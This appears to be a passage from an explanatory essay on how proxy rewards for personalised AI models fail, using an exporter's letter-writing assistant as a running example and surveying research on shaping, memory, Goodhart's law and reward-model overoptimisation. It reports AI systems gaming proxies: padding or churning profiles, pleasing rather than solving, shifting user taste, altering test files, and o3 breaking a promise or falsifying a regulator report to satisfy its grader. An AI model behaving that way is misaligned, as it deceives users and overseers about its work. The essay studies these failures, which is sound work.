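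| The customs form is right. | Not by reading it | When the goods reach the border | None |
| The assistant saves her three hours a week. | Only by comparison with similar work done without it | After some weeks of comparison | Some, if she chose and paid for it |
| The letter blaming the buyer is fair. | Only in part | When the buyer responds, if at all | High |

The conditions have to hold for the specific claim the user makes. The developers in METR's study could run their code within minutes and weren't trying to win an argument, so their opinion on whether it worked was probably sound. But they couldn't check in the same way how long the task would have taken without AI.

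If an assistant records only a thumbs up for an exporter's letter to a buyer, it can't tell whether she approved because the prices were right, the tone was polite or the letter took her side. It would learn more by asking her whether the prices were correct, and by waiting for the buyer's reply before asking whether the letter had been a good idea.

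## Does a larger profile update mean better understanding?

When the exporter corrects a draft, the assistant can save what it learned in her profile. EvoAgent's theoretical reward counts a larger update as a sign that the assistant understands her better.

For a new user, it is reasonable to treat a larger profile update as a sign of better understanding. An assistant with an empty profile doesn't know that the exporter quotes in euros, and once told, it can't remember this next Monday without writing it down. If the profile is still empty after a month, the assistant has probably learned little. But a large update doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant has learned much.

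### How large is an update?

EvoAgent's formula doesn't specify how to measure the size of an update. A developer could choose from several measures, each with its own errors:

| Measure | Large update, little learned | Small update, large effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Characters edited | The assistant rewrites the profile in tidier sentences. | "EUR" becomes "USD", and every later quotation is wrong. |
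| Fields changed | The assistant splits an address into street, town and postcode. | Ten new facts go into one field for notes. |
| Entries added | The assistant stores one preference in two wordings. | The assistant corrects an old entry. |
| Distance between embeddings | The exporter mentions a holiday, which is a new topic. | "Prefers formal letters" becomes "prefers informal letters". |

Gan, Gong and Liu (2026), in *Harness Evolution as Learning*, give an example of duplicate entries. They had a language model turn complaints about unsigned text messages into stored preferences. One run produced "Text messages should be signed with your first name", and another produced a longer sentence with the same meaning. In a count of entries, these would be two things learned.

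A more careful designer could measure how far the assistant's beliefs moved, rather than look at the profile's wording. Suppose the assistant thinks the exporter is equally likely to want a formal or an informal tone, then becomes 90% confident that the exporter wants a formal one. Its beliefs have moved by 0.53 bits according to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure. They would have moved just as far if the assistant had become 90% confident in the wrong tone.

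### Two quotations

Two assistants might each write a quotation for the buyer in Hamburg. One uses euros, as the exporter wants, and she sends the quotation unchanged. That assistant has nothing new to record, so its update size is zero.

The other assistant quotes in dollars. When the exporter objects, the assistant converts the total but not the unit prices. When she objects again, it converts the unit prices but not the freight. After her third correction, the profile has three new entries, one each for totals, unit prices and freight. If each entry counts as one unit and everything else is equal, EvoAgent's formula gives this assistant a value three units higher than it gives the assistant that got the quotation right.

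Recording the currency was the right response to the mistake, though one entry would have been enough. But the formula rewards the whole session, including the mistake that made the entries necessary. It would also reward entries that nobody asked for. In an example from Gan and colleagues, a complaint about a missing signature leads an agent to derive one rule requiring the user's full name and another about politeness.

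### Path and distance

Let u₀ be the profile at the start, u₁ the profile after the first session, and so on up to uₙ. Let d(u, v) be the distance between two profiles. Over n sessions, the update sizes add up to

d(u₀, u₁) + d(u₁, u₂) + … + d(uₙ₋₁, uₙ)

This is the length of the path the profile has travelled. What the exporter wants is progress towards an accurate profile, u\*, which is

d(u₀, u\*) − d(uₙ, u\*)

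For any ordinary distance, a detour can't be shorter than the direct route, so

progress ≤ d(u₀, uₙ) ≤ length of the path

The total update size is therefore only an upper limit on progress. If the total is zero, the profile has not improved, but a large total can also come from updates that made the profile worse.

For example, changing "formal" to "informal" inserts two characters, and changing it back deletes them. If the assistant alternates between these changes every week for a year, it is rewarded for 104 characters and ends with the profile it started with. An assistant whose profile is already complete and correct gets no reward. If it were maximising this reward, it would have a reason to introduce errors into the profile and then correct them.

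### Paying for the difference

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) encountered the same problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. As Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward on part of each lap.

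Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such a reward safely. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. With γ = 1, the payments over three steps are

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

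If γ is 1, the intermediate terms cancel, so the agent earns zero for a round trip. If γ is below 1, it earns (γ² − 1)Φ(s) for going from s to s′ and back, the same as for staying in s for two steps. Either way, the agent gains nothing by switching the tone back and forth.

Now suppose ten facts matter for the exporter's letters, and let Φ be the number that the profile has right. With γ = 1, the two reward schemes pay as follows:

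| What happens to the profile | Pay per line changed | Pay for the change in Φ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The quotation is right and nothing changes. | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant adds three lines about one currency. | 3 | 1 |
| The tone changes to "informal" and back. | 2 | 0 |
| A wrong line replaces a correct one. | 1 | −1 |

The session with three corrections still scores higher than the session with none, because the assistant learned something during it. But the assistant can't keep gaining points by forgetting the currency and relearning it, since it would lose a point each time it forgot. To make a correct first draft score higher, the designer also needs to reward the quotation itself.

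Ng and colleagues assumed that such a reward exists and proved that adding the payments leaves the best policy unchanged, because they lower the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). If γ = 1, the potential must also be zero in the final state, or the agent could gain by ending with a high potential. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent receiving these payments learns exactly as if Φ had been built into its initial estimates of how good each action is. The payments can therefore help an agent reach its goal sooner, but the goal must come from the original reward.

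EvoAgent's formula has no separate reward for good letters. A designer could drop the condition on the final state and reward a high Φ at the end. But the theorem would no longer apply, and the assistant's goal would be only as good as the choice of Φ.

### What should the potential measure?

Profile size would be a poor potential. The assistant could not gain reward by adding and deleting the same line, but it would still gain reward for padding that stays. In theory, the ideal potential is the total future reward the agent can achieve from each state, which would make learning easy, as Klassen notes. But to calculate it, the designer would already have to know how much each possible profile will help the exporter.

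One practical way to measure understanding is to check how accurately the system predicts something about the user. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model learned to teach simulated students who each had one of two learning styles. After every exchange, a second model estimated the probability of each style. The teacher was rewarded essentially for each rise in the probability given to the student's true style, and with this reward it learned to ask about learning style in its first turn.

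A judge model compared these lessons with those of a teacher trained without this reward. It rated them more personalised in 75% of comparisons but preferred them as conversations in only 40%. Using the logarithm of the probability worked better, with lessons rated more personalised in 74% of comparisons and preferred as conversations in 57.5%.

Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the teacher for the level of Φ at every turn instead of for its increase. This teacher prolonged conversations, because every additional turn brought another reward. Another version rewarded the second model's certainty, whether or not that model was right. That teacher tended to push students towards one style, and in one of the team's examples, a teacher insisted on hands-on activities with a student who had asked for stories. The teacher trained with only the ordinary reward behaved similarly, because that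 reward did not account for the student's style.

The researchers knew each student's true style because they had assigned it. The exporter's assistant has no such label, but it could try to predict her next correction. The designer could check these predictions against her actual edits, and a redundant profile entry would not make them more accurate. However, an assistant that always quotes in dollars can predict her next correction perfectly because its own error causes it. The designer would therefore have to test the predictions on a fixed set of old drafts that the assistant can't influence. Even then, a wrong customs code that she never notices would not count against the profile.

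### Questions after every task

An assistant can also enlarge its profile updates by asking more questions. EvoAgent asks new users about their main products and target markets, and adds one or two "guiding suggestions" after each task to fill in the profile. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether this helps.

It probably does at first. Suppose a question about currency takes the exporter 15 seconds to answer. Without it, there is a 50% chance that the first quotation will use the wrong currency, which takes two minutes to fix. The question then saves a minute on average, or four times what it costs. (It saves only one correction, since the assistant should learn from its first mistake.)

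After a year, the chance that a question prevents such a mistake may be only 2%. Each question then saves the exporter an average of 2.4 seconds but takes her 15 seconds to answer. With two questions after each of ten tasks every Monday, she would spend five minutes a week answering, or more than four hours a year. She could ignore the questions, but she would still have to read past them.

If the assistant were rewarded for the size of each profile update, it would be rewarded for every new answer, including the name of the user's dog. If it were rewarded for better predictions instead, an answer would count only if it helped to predict what she wants, so the assistant would have less reason to ask questions as it got to know her.

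### Ten lines or a hundred and fifty

Gan and colleagues tested whether a longer memory helps. Their benchmark, AppWorld-P, simulates everyday apps and gives each simulated user preferences that a program can check. The main score is the violation rate, the share of cases in which a preference applied and the agent broke it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

In one experiment, the user had eight preferences about text messages, payments and saved songs. The agent received between 0 and 150 lines of memory, all learned from earlier complaints about these preferences. In 360 runs at each length, the violation rate fell from about 77% with no memory to 20% with ten lines, then rose to between 25% and 27% with 20 to 150 lines.

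Most of the benefit came from the first ten lines. The later rise was small, and 150 lines were still far better than none. The experiment also provides little evidence about profiles with many different facts, because the researchers repeated statements from a limited pool to fill the longer memories.

Gan and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for an upper limit on the error. Suppose there are d preferences, the memory holds L statements, and the agent has n pieces of feedback, each correct with probability 1/2 + δ. Until the memory has room for every preference, the limit is roughly

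(d − L)/d + L · exp(−2δ² · n/L)

The first term represents preferences that the memory has no room for, so it is zero once the memory can hold them all. The second term grows with L because the same amount of feedback has to support more statements. With 8 preferences, 400 pieces of feedback and δ = 0.3, the limit is 0.50 for 4 statements, 0.001 for 8 and 0.55 for 20.

This is a good argument against recording more preferences than the evidence supports, but it doesn't fully explain the experiment. The longest memories repeated old statements, which doesn't reduce the amount of feedback behind each preference. Distraction or small conflicts between different wordings may explain the rise better.

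A correct profile entry may also fail to help because the model can't follow it reliably. In another experiment, stating a preference for signed text messages reduced violations from 100% to zero. But when each payment note had to include the total paid so far to that recipient, the agent still failed 44% of the time even when given the rule. A program that kept the total and wrote it into the note reduced the failure rate to zero. If the exporter wants each reminder to state the buyer's outstanding balance, the assistant may likewise need a ledger more than a longer profile.

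In a third experiment, agents updated their own memory or checks after each of 24 tasks. The violation rate was 88% with no memory and 7% with a clear description of all five preferences. Three of the four main methods cut the rate to between 40% and 50% after six tasks, but none improved much after that, and the best two finished at about 48%. An agent rewarded for the size of its updates could have kept earning reward for changes during the last 18 tasks.

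Part of the remaining gap was unavoidable, because the feedback omitted the exact wording required for two of the preferences. But this can't explain the whole gap, since an agent that received complete corrections and rewrote its entire memory each time still finished at about 78%.

### Keeping everything

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of deciding which completed tasks an agent should keep as examples. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, and another planned routes for a self-driving car.

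| What the agent kept | Hospital questions: records kept | Correct answers | Driving: records kept | Successful plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the initial examples | 100 | 16.9% | 180 | 40.5% |
| Every completed task | 2,411 | 13.0% | 2,125 | 32.5% |
| Tasks approved by an automatic check | 1,881 | 31.4% | 1,161 | 37.0% |
| Tasks whose results matched the known answer | 1,012 | 38.9% | 1,178 | 50.9% |

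Agents that kept everything in memory did worse than agents that added nothing, because they copied their own earlier mistakes. In the hospital task, the best memory was less than half the size of the largest and gave three times as many correct answers. However, it relied on known answers, which the exporter's assistant doesn't have. The automatic check was not always good enough, and in the driving task it did worse than leaving the initial examples unchanged.

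Even good experience can become less useful as an agent condenses it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had a model turn examples from the simulated shop WebShop into general lessons. Its success rate was 64% with lessons from 8 examples but only 20% with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. Stronger models can also lose some of the benefit. On a stream of visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40% without memory. With memory, it reached a peak of 58% but fell to 48% after 400 steps.

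### When the profile gets in the way

An assistant can remember a fact correctly and still use it where it doesn't belong. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 test items for detecting excessive agreement, repetitive answers and personal references that don't fit the question. Adding a memory lowered the models' scores by 26% to 61%. With GPT-4o-mini, simple retrieval of past text reduced the score from 83 to 56, while a more elaborate system, MemOS, reduced it to 42. Yet on a separate test of recall, MemOS scored 78 and simple retrieval scored 49.

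Some drop was inevitable, since a model without a memory has no personal details to misuse. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested cases in which memory should help. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% when the models had to ignore irrelevant memories, more than 97% when they had to resist a stored belief, and 16.5% when they needed a memory to answer well. The researchers searched for difficult cases and, in the first two groups, counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was bad, so these rates don't describe everyday use.

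Pulipaka and colleagues then gave the model only memories that closely resembled the question. With the strictest filter, inappropriate use of irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero and excessive agreement fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Aiming for a smaller memory is therefore no better than aiming for a larger one.

A single bad entry can lead a model to give wrong answers. In *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), simulated users expressed a mistaken view in one conversation, and a model later answered a related question. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's in 5.7% of cases when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and in 41.2% when it instead received notes from a memory system called Mem0. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure rose from 1.6% to 40.2%.

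Mem0 supplied only 1.3 notes per moral question on average, about 47 tokens in total, so the amount of stored text can't explain the effect. Bensal and colleagues suspect that the memory systems kept the user's claim but lost the context that corrected it. Accurate notes had a similarly strong effect in the other direction, leading models to the right answer on 72% to 87% of the moral questions they had first got wrong.

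Even an accurate description of the user can make answers worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages from synthetic users who made doubtful claims. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding someone else's profile made little difference, and adding a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause.

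This is also a problem for a potential that measures how well the assistant predicts the exporter's corrections. If she always deletes sentences that concede a point to the buyer, a profile entry recording this would be accurate and would raise Φ. The assistant might then stop writing such sentences, even when conceding the point would keep the buyer.

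## When does optimising a proxy harm the user?

Whether optimising an imperfect proxy helps or harms the user depends largely on what causes the proxy's errors and whether the system can raise the proxy's value by causing more of them.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four variants. In the examples here, the proxy is the share of letters the exporter sends unedited, except in the last row, where it is the usage count.

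| Variant | What happens | In the exporter's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky errors. | The assistant keeps the reminder template with the fewest edits, but the exporter mostly used it in weeks when she was too busy to edit. |
| Extremal | The proxy reaches values at which its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. | Among letters of 100 to 300 words, shorter ones need fewer edits and work better. A letter of 15 words needs no edits but omits the delivery terms. |
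| Causal | An intervention raises the proxy without advancing the goal. | The assistant delivers its drafts just before the exporter leaves the office, so she has no time to edit them. |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the proxy. | The maker pays skill authors per use, and one author splits the quotation skill into three so that each quotation counts three times. |

The extremal variant has two possible causes. A simple rule such as "shorter is better" may fit ordinary letters but not very short ones, just as a straight line can fit a small piece of a curve. Or the relationship between the proxy and what the user wants may change at some point. For example, if a draft is bad enough, the exporter gives up on it and writes the letter in her mail program, so the assistant logs no edits to its worst drafts.

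A change can also weaken a proxy by removing one of its causes, even when the change helps the user. If the maker corrects the exporter's price list, her quotations improve and she edits them less. The remaining edits are weaker evidence of quality because wrong prices no longer cause any of them.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post on an earlier version of this list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that regressional errors don't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is a good one, because regressional errors occur with every imperfect measure, but ordinary noise doesn't by itself make the user worse off.

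### Noise wastes part of the gain

Suppose the assistant writes 100 drafts of a letter and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Each score is the draft's value to the exporter plus an unrelated error. Value and error are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55.

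Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the winning score. The letter's value is therefore about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for means of zero is

expected value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If the error had three times the variance of the value, only a quarter of the score would be real.

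Only half the apparent gain is real, but the exporter still gets a letter 1.77 standard deviations better than a random draft. With a perfect measure, it would have been 2.51 standard deviations better. Under this rule, a higher score always means a higher expected value, so choosing from more drafts never hurts her, apart from the effort of writing them.

The rule assumes the value is normally distributed and the error is either normally distributed or stays within a narrow range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

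For example, suppose the proxy measures value perfectly, except that one draft in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring program. The fault adds a bonus so large and so variable that the draft with the biggest bonus always wins, whatever its value. The table compares the winning draft's average value under this fault and under ordinary noise.

| Drafts to choose from | Value with ordinary noise | Value with the rare fault |
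| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 100 drafts, usually none triggers the fault. With 1,000, at least one does about 63% of the time, and the winning draft is then no better than average. With 10,000, this happens almost every time.

Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this for errors that are independent of the value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, the expected value falls back to the average as selection becomes stricter. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. They also showed that penalising a model for departing from its original behaviour may not help against heavy-tailed errors, because the model can get a huge average reward by very rarely giving an answer with an enormous error,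 which hardly changes its overall behaviour.

Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models* to see which case applies in practice. These models are trained to predict people's ratings or preferences, and their predictions can then serve as rewards. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is one condition of the theorem that guarantees large gains. But the theorem also requires independent errors, and the team thinks real errors probably aren't independent.

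El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when excessive optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful, and prove that the tail of the error determines which occurs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* adds a benign case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation remains useful. "Harmful" can mean worse than with less optimisation, or worse than with none. Going from 100 drafts to 1,000 with the faulty scorer reduces the exporter's gain by almost half, but she still does better than with a random draft. Selection can leave her worse off than no selection only if whatever raises the error also lowers the value.

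### Solving and pleasing

An assistant can raise its proxy score by solving the exporter's problem or by pleasing her. Suppose each unit of effort spent solving the problem, such as by checking the delivery terms, adds 1 to both the score and her benefit. Each unit spent pleasing her, such as by making an uncertain answer sound confident, adds 2 to the score but subtracts 0.5 from her benefit, because she checks confident letters less carefully.

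| Effort on solving | Effort on pleasing | Proxy | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | −5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the past, the assistant put five units of effort into some letters and ten into others, always spending 80% of it on solving. Doubling the effort doubled both the proxy and the benefit, so the two correlated perfectly. A developer who compared the log with real outcomes would have concluded that the proxy was excellent.

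Optimisation then shifts units from solving to pleasing, because each unit moved raises the proxy by 1, even though it lowers the benefit to the exporter by 1.5. If the assistant spends all ten units on pleasing, the proxy reaches 20 and the exporter would have been better off without the letter. The version that serves her best spends all ten units on solving and has a proxy of 10. The assistant's proxy was 12 before optimisation, so a developer who rejects every update that lowers the proxy would reject that version.

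A few letters with a deliberately different split would have been enough to reveal the problem. More of the existing kind of data wouldn't have helped, because all of it came from the same split. That is why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressure it will guide.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The designer wants short journeys for everyone but rewards average speed. That proxy is sensible as long as the cars drive roughly like people, because faster traffic also gets people home sooner. But when the researchers optimised for speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them never got on.

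Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They start from a *base policy*, the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, which excludes measures that were never sensible. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, which sets a clear threshold for harm.

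In all five settings tested, including insulin dosing, pandemic restrictions and a language model, optimising the proxy without restraint reduced the true reward below that of the base policy. In the traffic simulator, where scores are negative because they count journey times, the true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,400.

They also proved how much a given correlation can guarantee. If r is the correlation under the base policy and gains are in standard deviations, then

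true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

where χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It becomes large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely did. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1.5. If χ² is 4, the true gain is at least 0.375. If χ² is 9, the limit drops to −0.375, so the user may be worse off.

The guarantee applies only if the base policy sometimes did everything the new policy does. The letter-writing assistant fails this condition. Its proxy correlated perfectly with the benefit, but only for letters with the 80% split, and the optimised assistant never writes such letters.

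### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can do harm even if nothing it rewards is bad in itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a system whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because any resources used for it could have gone to one in the objective.

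Suppose the assistant has ten minutes of computing time per letter to divide between wording and checking facts. The value of each task to the exporter is the base-2 logarithm of the minutes spent on it, so halving the time lowers that value by 1. The proxy measures only the wording.

| Minutes on wording | Minutes on checking | Proxy | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 3.17 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.32 | 4.64 |
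| 9 | 1 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.31 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.32 | −3.32 |

Optimisation helps at first because the assistant was neglecting the wording. Beyond the even split, further optimisation reduces the benefit to the user. The final step raises the proxy by only 0.01 and lowers the benefit by more than 3. A developer who stopped once the proxy had nearly levelled off would have avoided most of this loss.

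Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed and incomplete proxy for long enough pushes the person's overall utility below any given level. The first condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if improving an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it takes. The second is that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

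The exporter's losses are probably limited, because if the facts in her letters become unreliable, she can check them herself or stop using the assistant. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy. If the person can regularly update it to include whatever now matters most, the same model allows steady improvement, as long as the system doesn't waste resources or change things faster than the person can react. An exporter who complains about a wrong delivery term is informally updating the proxy, but she can do this only if she notices the error.

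### How much optimisation can a proxy take?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this rise and fall in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its ratings to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

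As optimisation increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, which measures how far its behaviour has moved. When the system writes n answers and picks the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold score is approximately

d · (α − βd)

where α describes how fast the score rises at first and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. With reinforcement learning, the formula is d · (α − β ln d), which declines more slowly. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, picking the best answer would work best at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain there would be 1.25, and it would be back to zero at d = 5.

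Gao and colleagues chose the formula for picking the best answer from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results with 60,000 well. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data generally led to higher gold scores. They point out that simple noise can't explain the decline, because under their assumptions about noise the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. The experiment compares one model's judgment with another's, so it doesn't show at what point optimising a proxy would start to harm real users.

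Newer theory links the limit to the amount of feedback. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that the gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the permitted divergence from the original model, M is the number of comparisons between answers in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given request. Once K exceeds the term containing M, more optimisation can't raise this ceiling; only more feedback can, and very slowly.

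The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest gain grew roughly with the square root of ln M, so increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The exact formula is uncertain because growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well in most settings, but growth in proportion to M fitted poorly.

The exporter's log might contain 500 comparisons between drafts, about 50 of them relevant to any one letter. Aouad and colleagues suggest keeping K near ln(pM). Here that is ln 50 ≈ 3.9, which corresponds to picking the best of about 135 drafts. An assistant that chose from 200 reminder templates would exceed that number. This is only a rough guide, partly because the proof treats the rewards of different answers as independent, while feedback on one letter also helps to judge similar ones.

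*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the designer specifies the proxy in astronomical detail. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy specified in modest detail will improve on the present situation. The paper calls this *Goldilocks' Law*. A letter-writing assistant can bring about far fewer outcomes than the agents in the catastrophe result, so the second part of the law is the relevant one for the exporter.

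### When the system changes the user

In all these examples, the exporter's preferences stay the same. But reading the assistant's letters for a year may also change her taste, and an assistant can raise its score by changing the taste of the person who judges it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) defines an auto-induced distributional shift as a change that a learning system causes in its own inputs. For the assistant, those inputs include the exporter's edits. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve the system's performance, *revealed* if the system would learn to cause it given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the system actually does so.

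Suppose the exporter edits 30% of letters written in a plain style. She edits 40% of the first ten letters in a flowery style, but then gets used to it and edits only 10%. Over 50 letters, she would edit 15 in the plain style or 8 in the flowery style. An assistant that compares the styles in the first weeks, judging each letter only by its own edits, will choose the plain style, while one that minimises edits over the whole year will choose the flowery style. The incentive to change her taste exists in both cases, but the short-sighted method does not reveal it.

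But hiding the incentive doesn't fully protect her. If the maker introduces the flowery style for some other reason, she may still get used to it, and the log will show an improvement.

It is unclear whether this harms the exporter, because her taste has changed. In January she would have found her June letters overwritten, but by June she thinks they are good and the old ones were dull. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies cases like this, where what people want can change and an AI system can influence it.

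Judging a change only by the user's earlier taste would count every acquired taste as damage, including what a writer learns from a good editor, while judging only by the later taste would excuse any manipulation that succeeded. A better test may be how the change came about, such as whether the user knew about it, would have agreed to it, and can easily reverse it. This test rules out deception, but it doesn't settle cases of mere habit, like that of the exporter, who was neither deceived nor asked about the flowery style.

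Some changes in behaviour are easier to judge because what the user wants stays the same. If the exporter edits less because she no longer checks the delivery terms, she still wants correct letters but is now less likely to get them. That is harm by both her old and new standards. Her edit count could also fall because her taste had changed, so the count alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

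### Does training teach a model to side with its grader?

A model may also base its answers on predictions about its *grader*, the program or model that scores them. This is hard to detect as long as the grader rewards what people want, because a model that aims for a high score then behaves exactly like one that aims to help people.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research gave models false beliefs in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted conflicting things. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. A second copy got documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what the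 grader and the leadership wanted, not how models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

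| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it received any documents, so most of its response came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

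A general improvement in absorbing documents is unlikely to explain the late version's behaviour. To test this explanation, the team also instilled beliefs about trivial matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set different authorities against each other. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, but behaviour changed little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

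Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred style. Two models that had learned to pass programming tests by altering the test files shifted more than the original models did. The average shift was 86 percentage points, compared with 33, for the one based on OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss-120b, and 15 points, compared with 2, for the one based on Kimi K2.5.

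The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. The team also had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably. A released model has usually had safety training, which might weaken the effect or merely teach the model what graders of safety tests reward.

EvoAgent doesn't train its model, so it can't acquire this tendency from its counts and success rates. A system like OpenClaw-RL, which trains a model on a judge's reading of the user's replies, could in principle acquire it. If the exporter's assistant learned that her thanks count as success, it might aim for thanks even when an honest warning about a customs form would serve her better. Højmark and colleagues didn't test such an assistant, which would probably get far less training than o3 did.

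## What happened when models were trained on user behaviour?

Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have each trained models on their users' reactions and published an account of something that went wrong. These cases are valuable because the users were real, though the companies decided which numbers to release.

### Why Meta's model kept saying goodbye

Users of the chatbot Meta AI can press and hold a message to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* how Meta trained a model to earn more hearts. The goal was user satisfaction, and they acknowledge that the heart is only a proxy for it.

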